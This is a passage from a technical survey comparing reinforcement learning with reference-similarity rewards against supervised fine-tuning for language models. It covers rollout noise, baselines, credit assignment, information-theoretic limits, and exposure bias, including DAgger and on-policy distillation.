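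Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, prove a related result for tasks made up of $n$ subproblems. If the reward is the share of subproblems solved, the signal-to-noise ratio of one rollout falls as $n^{-1/2}$, so the number of rollouts needed grows in proportion to $n$. Their theorem does not directly cover the toy case, because they subtract no baseline and measure the update of the whole text along one direction. They also show that a graded score, though noisy, is far less noisy than exact match. If the reward is 1 only when every subproblem is solved, and the model solves each with probability $p$, the ratio falls as $p^{n/2}$. With 20 subproblems and $p = 1/2$, that means roughly a million rollouts instead of about 20, ignoring constant factors.

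The figure of 400 depends on several assumptions:

- **Equal effects.** Every token matters as much as every other. If one token had ten times the effect, a hundredth of the rollouts would do, or about four. An opening "Yes" or "No" that determines the rest of an answer might be such a token.
- **Real choices everywhere.** Language models are nearly certain of many tokens. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, calculate the squared length of the vector $e_{y_t} - \pi_t$. With two possible tokens it is 0.5 for a coin flip and 0.0002 for a token sampled at a probability of 0.99. Tokens like the second barely affect the update and seldom change the score. If only 40 of the 400 positions are real choices, about 40 rollouts are enough.
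- **Independence.** No token changes what another is worth. BLEU breaks this assumption, because a matching word earns more when its neighbours match too.
- **Separate lessons.** What the model learns at one position has no effect at any other.

The last assumption is the least realistic, because all positions share the same parameters. Suppose one parameter moves all 400 choices towards the better token, as a general preference for plain wording might. Its update is the sum of the 400 pushes, $(\sum_j a_j)^2/T$, which is never negative, so no rollout pushes the parameter the wrong way. The update has mean 1 and standard deviation about 1.4, so averaging two rollouts is enough to make the signal equal the noise. So we should expect a model trained on similarity to pick up general habits of the references, such as their length and tone, well before it learns which word belongs in a particular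 sentence.

The rollouts can also be spread over many steps. With a small learning rate, the noise of successive updates partly cancels while the signal adds up. This kind of noise mostly increases the compute needed for training. In the toy case, learning a single word choice to this standard takes 160,000 generated tokens, while one reference has 400.

### What baselines can and cannot remove

Suppose the toy score ran from 0 to 1, like BLEU, and averaged 0.5. Without a baseline, the signal would equal the noise only after about $T^2$, or 160,000, rollouts. Subtracting a baseline of 0.5 reduces this to about 400. A single baseline for the whole prompt can't reduce it much further, because it removes only what the rollouts have in common, and the remaining noise comes from the other tokens in the same rollout.

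Estimating the baseline takes fairly little compute. Ranzato and colleagues trained a small linear model to predict the reward from the network's internal state. Leave-one-out methods compare each rollout with the average of the others. In the toy case, the variance with a group of eight is only about a seventh higher than with the exact baseline. GRPO includes the rollout's own reward in the mean, which at this group size shrinks the expected update by one eighth but doesn't change its direction.

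GRPO's division by the standard deviation has a bigger effect. If eight rollouts have cosine similarities between 0.81 and 0.82, the division gives them weights as large as if they had ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. Some of the differences may reflect quirks of the encoder rather than quality, and the model trains on them at full strength. But graded scores seldom tie exactly, so similarity rewards mostly avoid the empty updates that *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes for rewards based on correct answers.

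A more elaborate baseline can still make training more stable. Li and colleagues give more weight to rollouts whose tokens have produced large gradients so far, and they compute a separate baseline for each position. On math problems, their method with four rollouts per prompt did about as well as with 32, and it used about two thirds fewer tokens. Much of the benefit came from preventing sudden collapses during training. But when the only reward comes at the end, this baseline doesn't identify which tokens contributed to it. Two rollouts have different advantages at the same position only because their final scores differ.

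A critic can reduce the noise further. It is a second network that predicts the final score from an unfinished text, so the change in its prediction after each token estimates that token's contribution. In the toy case, a perfect critic would remove all the noise, but it would have to detect changes of one part in 400. Li and colleagues describe critics for language models as notoriously hard to train, and according to Yang and colleagues, they are commonly about as large as the model itself, which adds substantial memory and computation. A developer could make the critic's task easier by giving it the reference, since only the model being trained has to work without it.

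Partial rollouts replace the critic with more sampling. The model writes several endings to the same unfinished text, and their average score estimates how good the beginning was. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) calculated expected BLEU this way in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. The method removes the noise from earlier tokens but not from later ones. At the first position of the toy text, it takes about 200 endings for each of the two tokens before the difference between their average scores equals the noise. That is 400 rollouts again, and they help with only one position, whereas 400 complete rollouts help with every position. Partial rollouts therefore make more sense at a few turning points than at every token. For models that reason before answering, reference-likelihood methods such as VeriFree can instead compute part of the average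 exactly.

### Scoring parts of a text

Many scorers can also evaluate an unfinished text, so the reward can arrive in instalments. Each token then gets credit only for the instalments that come after it, since it can't have influenced the earlier ones. Li and colleagues calculate that this halves the reward noise, averaged over the text. Crediting each token only with its immediate gain would remove the noise entirely in the toy case, but would introduce a bias in real text, because a word may score well now and lead to a worse sentence.

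Giving credit to individual words also preserves the scorer's mistakes. Suppose ROUGE-L gave a word credit whenever it lengthened the longest common subsequence. In rollout C, the third word, "gas", makes the sentence false, but it would get full credit because "Yeast turns … gas" occurs in that order in the reference. The next word, "into", would get none.

Fu and colleagues apply the idea to long reasoning. They extract a list of intermediate results from one reference solution and have another language model check how many of them the rollout has reached by the end of each quarter. Each quarter earns the increase. Reaching the final answer counts as reaching every intermediate result, so the model isn't penalised for finding a shorter route. On synthetic maths problems of adjustable length, they compared this with giving the same partial credit to the rollout as a whole:

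| Problem length | Credit per rollout | Credit per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 76% solved | 65% solved |
| 16 | 33% | 42% |
| 24 | 9% | 19% |

Credit per quarter did worse on the shortest problems and better on longer ones, as expected if noise matters more in long texts. However, a language model judged the progress, so the gain might not carry over to a similarity formula.

Fu and colleagues also describe a continuum between ordinary reinforcement learning and imitation. If the final answer is the only point the model has to reach, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning with one reward at the end. If every prefix of the reference is such a point, the method approximates token-by-token imitation. Placing the points closer together reduces the noise but also gives the model less freedom in how it reaches them.

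*Supervised Reinforcement Learning* shortens the text that each score covers. It splits an expert's solution into steps, shows the model the steps so far, and lets it think before writing the next one. The reward is the similarity between the model's step and the expert's. *DeepTool* (2026) does much the same for models that use software tools, so a demonstration with $n$ steps becomes $n$ training examples. But in both methods the model always continues from the expert's earlier steps, as in SFT, so it never has to recover from its own mistakes in earlier steps.

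Per-token rewards exist, but mostly for special cases. *Token-Level Credit Assignment Optimization for Generative Document Retrieval* (2026) compares the network's internal states for a generated document identifier with those for the correct one, token by token. A document identifier is a much easier case than a paragraph with many good versions. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) divides a single final reward among the parts of a text using Shapley values, a method from game theory that credits each part with its average contribution over all the orders in which the parts could be added. Computing these values exactly requires many extra scores, so the paper's method approximates them.

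The references can also supply per-token rewards without a similarity formula. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) show in *Beyond Imitation* that SFT implicitly learns such rewards. They recover them by comparing the SFT model with a baseline, then use them to train the model further with reinforcement learning. They report that the resulting models outperform the original SFT models on instruction-following benchmarks. In on-policy distillation, a second model provides a target at every token of the rollout.

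*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) gives an idea of how much credit assignment matters by itself, because it compares two methods that compute the same advantages from several rewards and differ only in which tokens receive them. On a database query writing task with three rewards, matching each reward to its relevant tokens raised average accuracy by 1.3 points in one model and 1.6 in another. These gains are modest, but the rewards check specific requirements, and the result may be different for a similarity score over a long text.

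### Bits per rollout

Information theory leads to a similar comparison. In its best-known version, *LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) argues that supervised learning provides a number of bits proportional to the number of tokens, whereas a policy gradient provides a roughly constant number per rollout, regardless of its length. With thousands of tokens per rollout, reinforcement learning would absorb about 1,000 times less information per token.

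If the argument is right, LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed, should learn as well as training all the parameters, provided the added ones can store the information from the rewards. Thinking Machines Lab tested this on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 rollouts each, which makes 320,000 bits at one bit per rollout. The smallest possible LoRA for the model had about 3 million parameters, more than enough to store them, and it learned as well as training all the parameters. This fits the argument but doesn't measure the number of bits. The reward also depended only on whether the answer was correct. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a blog post with 60 small training runs, used the same kind of reward and supports the same conclusion.

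A graded score can carry more than one bit, which is the most a pass-or-fail reward can carry. In the toy case, the number of better tokens in a rollout varies around 200 with a standard deviation of 10, so the score has an entropy of about 5.4 bits. But the reference carries 400 bits, one for each token, so even a perfect learner would need at least 75 rollouts to work out all 400 better tokens from their scores. The information in the score grows with the logarithm of the text's length, while the information in the reference grows in proportion to the length. The claim of one bit per rollout is therefore too low for similarity rewards, but the gap remains large for long texts. The blog post *sft v rl* (2025) points out that per-token rewards could close this gap, because they can carry a number of bits proportional to the length.

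Reinforcement learning also needs more computation per sample, because the model must first write a whole text, and this widens the gap. *bits per sample*, an essay on the same comparison, multiplies the number of samples per unit of computation by the number of bits per sample, and reinforcement learning has the lower value for both.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) asks why reinforcement learning works so well in that case. This may be partly because many useful changes need few bits. The 300-token reference from earlier, with a probability of 0.6 per token, contains about 221 bits that the model doesn't already have. Many of those bits specify choices between equally good words. A preference that applies throughout the text, like the shared parameter in the toy case, takes far less information to learn.

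### Limits of averaging

More rollouts remove noise but leave the different optimum in place. The difference shows even at a single token. Let $Q_v$ be the average score of texts that continue with token $v$, and $V$ the average over all continuations. With unlimited rollouts, the change to the logit of $v$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta z_v\big] \propto \pi_v\,(Q_v - V)$$

Suppose texts that continue with "turns" score 0.5 on average and all others 0.2. Then $V$ is 0.215, and the change for "turns" is 0.05 × 0.285, or about 0.014, while SFT's change is 0.95. Averaging removes the scatter around 0.014 but doesn't bring the change closer to 0.95. A higher learning rate wouldn't make the two methods equivalent either, because the ratio between their changes differs from token to token.

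The factor $\pi_v$ also means that rare tokens get very small updates on average, and in practice they usually get no specific update at all. A token with a probability of 0.001 is missing from 99.2% of groups of eight rollouts, even if every rollout reaches the position where it belongs. It takes about 690 rollouts to have an even chance of sampling it once. Choshen and colleagues made this point about machine translation, where training typically drew between 1 and 20 samples at a time, over 1 to 100 passes through the data, so only a few different tokens were likely to come up in a given context, mostly those the model already favoured.

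A token that isn't sampled can still become more probable. When the model samples "produces" and the text scores below the baseline, the logit of every other token rises in proportion to its current probability. But a wrong token's logit rises as much as that of a right token with the same starting probability. A rare token may also become more probable through training on other prompts, where the model did sample it in similar contexts. Neither effect depends on this token being in the reference.

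Starting from a good model reduces the problem. Ranzato and colleagues could not get a plain policy gradient to converge in reasonable time from a random start, so they trained with SFT first, then gradually switched to reinforcement learning, beginning with the last few words of each text. Today's starting models give many reasonable answers a fair probability, but a technical term or an unusual fact in the reference may still be too improbable to sample. A developer could add the reference to the group as an extra rollout. Every reference token would then get an update, but that update would be the SFT update multiplied by the reference's advantage.

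## Can a similarity score add information that the references lack?

The rollouts come from the model, and the score depends only on the rollout, the reference and a fixed formula, so it is hard to see how the score could add new information. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) state this objection in general form in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, then try to explain why reinforcement learning often does better anyway.

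They mainly study preference data, in which people have marked the better of two answers. Offline training on such pairs, for example with direct preference optimization (DPO), directly raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one. Online training first fits a reward model to the pairs, then samples new answers from the language model and trains it on the reward model's scores.

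The objection rests on the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing data can lose information about where the data came from but can't add any. The reward model is made from the pairs and the starting model, and offline training has both. The reward model scores new rollouts by extrapolating from the old human judgments, so sampling produces no new ones.

### When reinforcement learning returns the supervised model

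Swamy and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the two approaches end at the same model. The reward model gives each answer a number $r(y)$, and the probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(y_1) - r(y_2))$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A language model can serve as a reward model of this kind if we set $r(y) = \log \pi(y|x)$. Suppose that every available reward function is the log-probability of some available language model. Online and offline training then fit the same functions to the same judgments, so the best reward is $\log \hat\pi$, where $\hat\pi$ is the best model that offline training could find. Reinforcement learning on this reward, with an entropy bonus of weight 1, has the optimum

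$$\pi(y|x) \propto \exp\big(\log \hat\pi(y|x)\big) = \hat\pi(y|x)$$

The theorem holds for any amount of data, but it assumes perfect optimisation at both stages. With a KL penalty instead of the entropy bonus, online training produces the same model as DPO, as long as the language model can represent the best possible solution.

Swamy and colleagues note that the same reasoning applies to references. If a developer fitted a reward to the references by maximum likelihood, the reward would be the log-probability of the SFT model, and reinforcement learning would just return that model. But developers choose BLEU or an embedding cosine beforehand rather than fitting it to the references, so the theorem doesn't cover these scores.

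Another of their theorems covers SPIN, a method that trains a model to prefer each reference over its own rollout. With a linear loss, SPIN's update is the SFT update plus a term that lowers the probability of the rollouts. This term averages to zero because every rollout has the same weight, so linear SPIN is noisy SFT in the strict sense. A similarity reward gives rollouts different weights, so its effect doesn't average to zero.

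### Why online training won anyway

Swamy and colleagues tested the theory on summaries of Reddit posts, with Pythia language models. They used the DPO loss for both approaches and trained the reward model from the same checkpoint and the same pairs as the offline model. For online training, they sampled 25 summaries per post, ranked them with the reward model, and used the best and worst as a new pair. GPT-4o then compared the results with summaries written by people. The version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference gives these win rates, averaged over three runs for the DPO variants:

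| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from offline DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online training beat offline training by about six points from the same SFT checkpoint, with the same number of updates. Both used the same loss and regularisation, so these can't explain the gap. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training raised the win rates by only about half a point, which is evidence against the idea that extra samples, though they contain no new information, make the best model easier to find. Swamy and colleagues also tested whether online training wins because reward models make better use of varied data. They replaced the human judgments with GPT-4o's judgments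 of samples from a single model, and online training on top of offline DPO still raised the win rate from 56.8% to 65.2%.

They did find that reward models predicted preferences on held-out pairs better than language models used as reward models, and also picked better summaries from a set of samples. This alone doesn't explain the gap, because it leaves open why the same data produces a better judge than writer.

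Their preferred explanation is the generation-verification gap, the idea that checking an answer can be simpler than writing one. In a maze, a few examples are enough to learn that a good route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while learning to walk the maze directly requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. If neural networks learn simple functions from less data, the reward model can learn the simple rule, and reinforcement learning then only has to consider language models that are optimal under some simple rule, whereas offline training has to choose among all language models. Both would reach the same result with unlimited data, so the advantage of reinforcement learning is that it learns more from limited data.

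If this explanation is right, the advantage of online training should disappear when checking a text is as hard as writing one. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. With two-word summaries, online training raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the other case, they ranked summaries by ROUGE-L against a reference that the reward model was not given. Offline DPO scored 0.354 on ROUGE-L, online DPO 0.352, and a second pass of offline DPO 0.358. Checking was as hard as writing here because predicting ROUGE-L would have required the reward model to contain the reference for every post, and a model with that information could generate the references directly.

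These results fit the hypothesis, but they come from one kind of task and fairly small models. The first test may also have shown no gain simply because a two-word summary leaves little room for improvement.

### Does the gap apply to similarity rewards?

In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model had to predict the ROUGE-L score without the reference. In reinforcement learning on similarity, the scorer has the reference and computes the score exactly, so the test is not evidence against similarity rewards.

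The gap as Swamy and colleagues define it probably doesn't apply here either. In their account, the advantage comes from learning a simple reward function from limited data, but a fixed scorer isn't learned. On a training prompt, the reference makes both checking and writing trivial, since the best text is a copy of the reference. New prompts are the difficult case, and there the scorer isn't used because there is no reference.

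A looser version of the idea may still hold, though this is an inference that their experiments don't test. Suppose hundreds of answers about storing food agree in substance but differ in wording. How to store each food may be much easier to predict from the prompt than the exact wording of the answer. SFT trains the model on both, whereas an embedding reward mostly ignores the wording. The scorer would then narrow down what the model has to learn, as the simple reward does in the maze.

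### What the scorer and the starting model contribute

The data-processing inequality can also show how much the scorer could add. Let $G$ stand for what makes an answer good, $D$ for the references, $S$ for the scorer and $\pi_0$ for the starting model. Sampling noise tells us nothing about $G$, so the information $I$ about $G$ in the trained model $\theta$ has an upper limit:

$$I(G;\theta) \le I(G; D, \pi_0) + I(G; S \mid D, \pi_0)$$

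SFT is limited to the first term. The second is the information about good answers that the scorer adds to what the references and the starting model already contain. This term is zero if the scorer is built only from the starting model and these references, as in the Swamy experiments. An encoder trained on other text doesn't meet this condition, so the objection doesn't apply to it.

The formula gives only an upper limit. Swamy and colleagues' offline and online models had access to the same information, but one still performed better. So even if the sceptic is right that a scorer adds no information, it could still make a difference.

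Even BLEU adds information, because it determines which differences from the reference matter. Swapping the halves of the bread reference, "Yeast turns sugar into gas, and the gas lifts the dough", gives "The gas lifts the dough, and yeast turns sugar into gas." BLEU scores this version 0.72, higher than any of the three earlier rollouts, because most short runs of words survive the swap. ROUGE-L scores it only 0.45, because it depends on the order of the whole text. SFT makes no such distinctions. If "The" and "Salt" start out equally likely as the first word, SFT lowers their probabilities equally, although "The" can begin a correct answer and "Salt" probably can't.

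The scorer's assumptions can also be wrong, and they add information only where they are right. BLEU, for example, ranked the false rollout about yeast above both correct ones. But its assumptions are probably right fairly often, since Chang and colleagues found that its rankings agree with human preferences almost as often as reward models' rankings do.

An embedding network adds much more information from its own training, so a model rewarded for embedding similarity learns from the network's training data as well as from the references. If that model beats SFT, the embedding network may be the reason, and SFT might do just as well if the developer used the same network to choose its training texts.

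The starting model matters to both methods, but in reinforcement learning it also supplies the texts that the scorer ranks. Chaudhry (2026) shows how much this can matter in *Is it RL or Data?*. He used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model on counting problems, with a reward of 1 for the correct number. The starting model solved 42.5% of the test problems per attempt, and the trained models solved between 70% and 77%. But given 64 attempts on each of 100 problems, the starting model solved 98 and the trained models about 96. GRPO made the model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally.

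If the starting model never writes anything good, the scorer has nothing useful to select. Chang and colleagues had to train Llama-3.1-8B with SFT on 50,000 examples before using BLEU as a reward, because the model couldn't yet handle chat-style prompts well.

### Giving the scorer's information to SFT

One could test what the scorer contributes by giving SFT the same information, for example by training on all the paraphrases that the scorer rates as equally good. RAML did this with edit distance, as described earlier. The recent attempts come from sign language translation, where models turn video into text. *Beyond a Single Reference* (2026) found no measurable gain from adding paraphrases to the training data. *Target-Side Paraphrase Augmentation for Sign Language Translation with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that training only on paraphrases can lead a model away from the single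 reference used to evaluate it. Its method therefore trains on the original references and three GPT-4o paraphrases of each, then on the originals alone. Neither design isolates the contribution of a similarity scorer, because the language model that writes the paraphrases also adds knowledge.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also preserves the starting model's relative probabilities for texts that the scorer rates equally. SFT on paraphrases instead teaches the proportions in the developer's data, which can differ from the starting model's unless the developer samples the texts from that model.

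This leads to a better control, which is SFT on the model's own best-scoring samples. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the general method rejection sampling and describes it as widely used but poorly documented. The developer samples several answers per prompt, scores them, and applies the SFT loss to the best. With the same prompts, references, scorer and starting model, several comparisons become possible:

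| Comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|
| SFT on the best-scoring samples, against SFT on random samples | Whether selection by similarity to the references helps |
| SFT on samples chosen by BLEU, against SFT on samples chosen by an embedding | Whether the choice of scorer matters |
| SFT on the best-scoring samples, against SFT on the references | Whether the model's own selected texts teach more than the references |
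| SFT on the best-scoring samples, against reinforcement learning | Whether fresh samples and bad examples help |

The result also depends on how the developer ranks the samples. Suppose the developer picks the best of eight samples, where the possible answers are the three herb answers A, B and C and the compromise D, with the starting probabilities used earlier. If each reference is a separate training example, A wins 39% of the time, B 37%, C 24% and D less than 1%, almost the same mixture as SFT. If the developer ranks samples by average similarity to all the references, B wins 64% of the time and D 34%. Only the second ranking favours the consensus, as reinforcement learning does. With one reference per prompt, a difference between this control and reinforcement learning could therefore come from their different targets rather than from fresh samples or bad examples.

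Chaudhry ran the last of these comparisons with exact answers instead of similarity. He sampled 192 answers per prompt from the starting model, kept the correct ones and applied SFT. For each set of prompts, he tried nine combinations of training settings for SFT and only one for GRPO. When every model always chose the most probable next token, the starting model solved 67.3% of the test problems, the SFT models between 65.9% and 69.6%, and the GRPO models between 74.3% and 78.8%. On one set of prompts, GRPO led by 10.9 points, and repeating SFT for three rounds with fresh samples closed 3.2 points of that gap. The rest could come from other differences, such as GRPO learning from wrong answers, refreshing its samples 300 times, or using a higher learning rate.

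So SFT on good samples may underestimate what a scorer contributes. In Chaudhry's case, this may be partly because most of the correct answers came from easy prompts. On the mixed set, only 595 of 7,961 came from hard prompts. Keeping the best-scoring sample for every prompt would avoid this imbalance. Chaudhry also cites other studies in which similar filtering came close to GRPO when the developers drew new samples at every step.

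Two older results suggest that the bad samples matter too. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) reports only a marginal improvement from SFT on the best samples and proposes training on the contrast between the best and worst. *SelfCite* (2025) trains models to cite the passages that support their answers. SFT on the best samples raised the citation score from 64.1 to 68.4, while training on preferences between good and bad citations raised it to 71.5. Neither paper used similarity to a reference as the reward.

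*Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (2026) comes closer. It applies SFT to outputs chosen by minimum Bayes risk decoding, which uses no references. With a Llama model, this raised BLEURT, a learned similarity metric, only from 0.626 to 0.632, whereas GRPO with a reference-based reward reached 0.687. In another case, GRPO did better on BLEURT (0.726 against 0.641) but worse on ROUGE-L (0.167 against 0.233). The two methods differ in both training method and access to references, so we can't tell which caused the difference. Applying SFT to outputs chosen from the same samples by similarity to the references would separate the two effects.

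## Does training on the model's own outputs cure exposure bias?

Apart from the benefit of the scorer's ranking, training on rollouts may also help simply because the model wrote them. During SFT, the model predicts each token from the reference text before it, but in use it predicts each token from text it has written itself. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and it was one of Ranzato and colleagues' reasons for training on whole-text scores.

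### One wrong word and what follows

Suppose that after SFT on the bread reference, "Yeast turns sugar into gas, and the gas lifts the dough", the model still gives "gas" a probability of 0.10 after "Yeast turns". One answer in ten then continues from "Yeast turns gas", a prefix that the reference doesn't contain. The most natural next word is still "into", and "sugar" fits after that because "gas" has already been used. A longer answer might then explain that bread gets sweeter as it rises. Every word after "gas" is a reasonable continuation of the text before it, but the answer is false.

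Rollout C began the same way and still ended correctly, with "and the gas lifts the dough". Exposure bias matters less the more often a model recovers like this.

### The classical bounds

Suppose a model trained by behaviour cloning makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ at each step when the expert took all the earlier steps. Over $T$ steps of its own, it can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes on average. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates this bound from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. The bound grows with the square of $T$ because a mistake can lead to a situation that training never covered, where the model may go wrong at every remaining step. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and 300 tokens, a model that always recovers at once makes 0.3 mistakes on average, and one that never recovers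 makes about 41. At 600 tokens, the averages are 0.6 and about 149.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The learner acts on its own, and the expert then labels every state the learner reached with the action it would have taken. The learner trains on these labels together with all the earlier data, and the cycle repeats. The expected number of mistakes is then at most about $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now the error rate on the states that the learner visits. The factor $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to this total if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can repair any mistake within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and mistakes grow only linearly with length. But if one mistake can ruin everything that follows, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and DAgger has no advantage.

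For the bread answer, DAgger would need an expert who can supply a good next word after "Yeast turns gas", and a collection of references can't do that.

### When cloning avoids the square

The quadratic bound holds for some learning problems, but SFT may not be one of them. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse cloning with the log loss, which is the SFT loss. If the expert is deterministic, the shortfall in reward compared with the expert is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

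$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ the number of models the learner chooses among, and $R$ the largest possible total reward. Length appears nowhere by itself. If each token can earn up to one point, $R$ equals the length and the shortfall grows linearly. If the whole text earns a single score between 0 and 1, the shortfall doesn't grow with length at all.

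The proof measures error per text rather than per step. A deterministic expert and the model write the same text until the first point where they differ, so the chance that they ever differ is the same whether we follow the expert's text or the model's. The log loss limits this chance directly, and a text that goes wrong can lose at most $R$ in reward. The $T^2\epsilon$ worst case requires many texts with one mistake each, and the log loss limits how many texts contain any mistake.

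The result requires that some setting of the model's parameters reproduce the expert exactly. It also requires the model to use the same parameters at every position, as transformers do, because otherwise $\log|\Pi|$ grows with length. People who write references are not deterministic, and for experts who vary their answers, Foster and colleagues show that the number of demonstrations needed can still grow as the square of the length when every token earns reward. Their lower bounds also apply to methods that can question the expert during training, so DAgger does not avoid this growth in general.

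Foster and colleagues found that clones of a simulated walker and an Atari player did not get worse as episodes lengthened from 50 to 500 steps. A small GPT-2 model that learned to close brackets did get worse with length. They attribute this to the task, since longer bracket strings need a more complex expert.

A real model can't match its references' authors exactly, so the first condition fails to some degree. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds that in this case, next-token prediction can multiply the unavoidable error by a factor that grows with length. It suggests that efficient changes to the training method probably wouldn't do much better in the worst case, but leaves open whether some ways of consulting the expert during training would do better.

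### What a similarity reward supplies

Reinforcement learning on similarity removes the mismatch in prefixes, at least on the training prompts, because the model trains on texts it wrote itself from the first token. But the model gets only one score for the finished text, rather than a demonstration of how to continue from a prefix such as "Yeast turns gas".

The model can still learn to recover from an error if a rollout happens to correct it. "Yeast turns gas, or rather sugar, into gas, and the gas lifts the dough" has a BLEU score of 0.65, higher than rollout C's 0.56, so the correction does raise the score. But this comparison is rarely available. If one rollout in ten contains the error and the model corrects a fifth of those, only about 7% of groups of eight rollouts contain both a corrected and an uncorrected version.

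GRPO also compares each rollout with all the others for the same prompt, not just those that made the same mistake. Suppose the remaining six rollouts in the group score 0.80. The group's mean is then 0.75, and the update makes both the corrected and the uncorrected text less probable. Averaged over very many rollouts, training would still favour the correction over other continuations of the same error. With a realistic number of rollouts, it mostly teaches the model to avoid writing "gas" in the first place. That also reduces exposure bias, but only for errors that the model makes on the training prompts and that the scorer detects.

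Foster and colleagues describe one kind of feedback that could make training on the model's own outputs worthwhile. In an artificial two-step task, a learner that receives the expert's own valuation of every action in the states it visits needs only a few episodes, even if the expert's behaviour is too complicated to copy without a great deal of data. A similarity reward also measures quality, so it might offer some of this advantage, but it provides only one noisy total per text rather than the expert's valuation of each action.

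### A teacher for every token

On-policy distillation combines the model's own prefixes with token-by-token guidance. The model being trained, called the student, writes a text, and a second model, the teacher, computes its own probabilities at every position of that text. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) gives the simplest form, in which each token has its own advantage:

$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

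If the student gives "gas" a probability of 0.10 after "Yeast turns" and the teacher gives it 0.01, the advantage is −2.3. If both then give "into" the same probability, its advantage is zero. Unlike a GRPO update, this one penalizes the mistaken word, "gas", but not the "into" that follows it.

Other versions use the KL divergence to compare the two models' probabilities for every possible next token. The teacher can then raise the probability of a good continuation even if the student didn't sample it, much as DAgger's expert would. *OPRD* (2026) notes that the divergence between student and teacher over whole texts is exactly the sum of such next-token divergences, one per position.

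| Method | Who writes the prefixes | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | author of the reference | the reference's next token, at every position |
| Similarity reward | the model | one score per text |
| DAgger | mostly the model | the expert's action, at every position |
| On-policy distillation | the model | the teacher's probabilities, at every position |

*Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) notes that on-policy distillation can be written as reinforcement learning with a reward for every token, and that its optimum is the teacher itself. With unlimited data, SFT on the teacher's texts would produce the same model. Comparing the two methods therefore comes close to isolating the effect of training on the model's own prefixes, since the target stays the same, whereas a similarity reward would change it. The comparison is imperfect because the two methods usually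 minimise the KL divergence in opposite directions.

The teacher has an exposure problem too. After "Yeast turns gas into", a good teacher may also give "sugar" a high probability, because few other words fit. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) reports this problem in current models, with Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b as teachers and Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the student. After the student had trained on the teachers' texts, its next-token predictions on its own text differed more and more from its predictions on teacher text as the texts got longer. The paper takes this as evidence of exposure bias. The teachers' predictions showed the same growing difference, so some of the growth may only reflect how different the two kinds of text become.

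One remedy is to let the teacher write several tokens from the student's prefix. *Teacher Should Think Ahead* (2026) finds that this makes the guidance less noisy, but each extra teacher token moves the text further from what the student would have written, which brings back some exposure bias. In *Meet Students Where They Are*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead train the teacher to continue unfinished student texts, rewarding it for reaching the correct answer. They report that students taught by this teacher score higher on maths benchmarks.

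### Older measurements of exposure bias

The main attempts to measure exposure bias directly date from 2019 to 2022 and used small models. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained a transformer on Wikipedia articles and had it continue either real text or its own text. If exposure bias were serious, the model should have written much better continuations after real text. But BLEU and similar measures differed by about 1% or less, and the difference did not grow as the prefixes lengthened from 20 to 60 words. Shuffling the words of a real prefix lowered BLEU by 6 to 9%, so the test could detect the effect of a damaged prefix. Even after shuffled prefixes, the model eventually returned to passable text, which He and colleagues call self-recovery.

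Human raters also scored the continuations almost equally. After 60-word prefixes, the average quality rating was 3.61 out of 5 when the prefix was real text and 3.59 when the model had written it. He et al. caution that a model that ignored its context entirely would pass their test.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, reached the opposite conclusion. They treated a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia as the expert and measured how far the original GPT-2 departed from it, first on real text and then on its own. The total error grew almost as the square of the length. The size of the effect depended heavily on how the model chose its words:

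| Decoding method | Extra error on the model's own text |
|---|---|
| Beam search, 5 candidates | 70% |
| Greedy | 61% |
| Plain sampling | 39% |
| Sampling at temperature 1.2 | 25% |

Arora and colleagues also show why perplexity on real text, the usual measure of a language model, doesn't capture this. Log perplexity correlated almost perfectly with the error per step on real text, but its correlation with the error on the model's own text was only 0.40.

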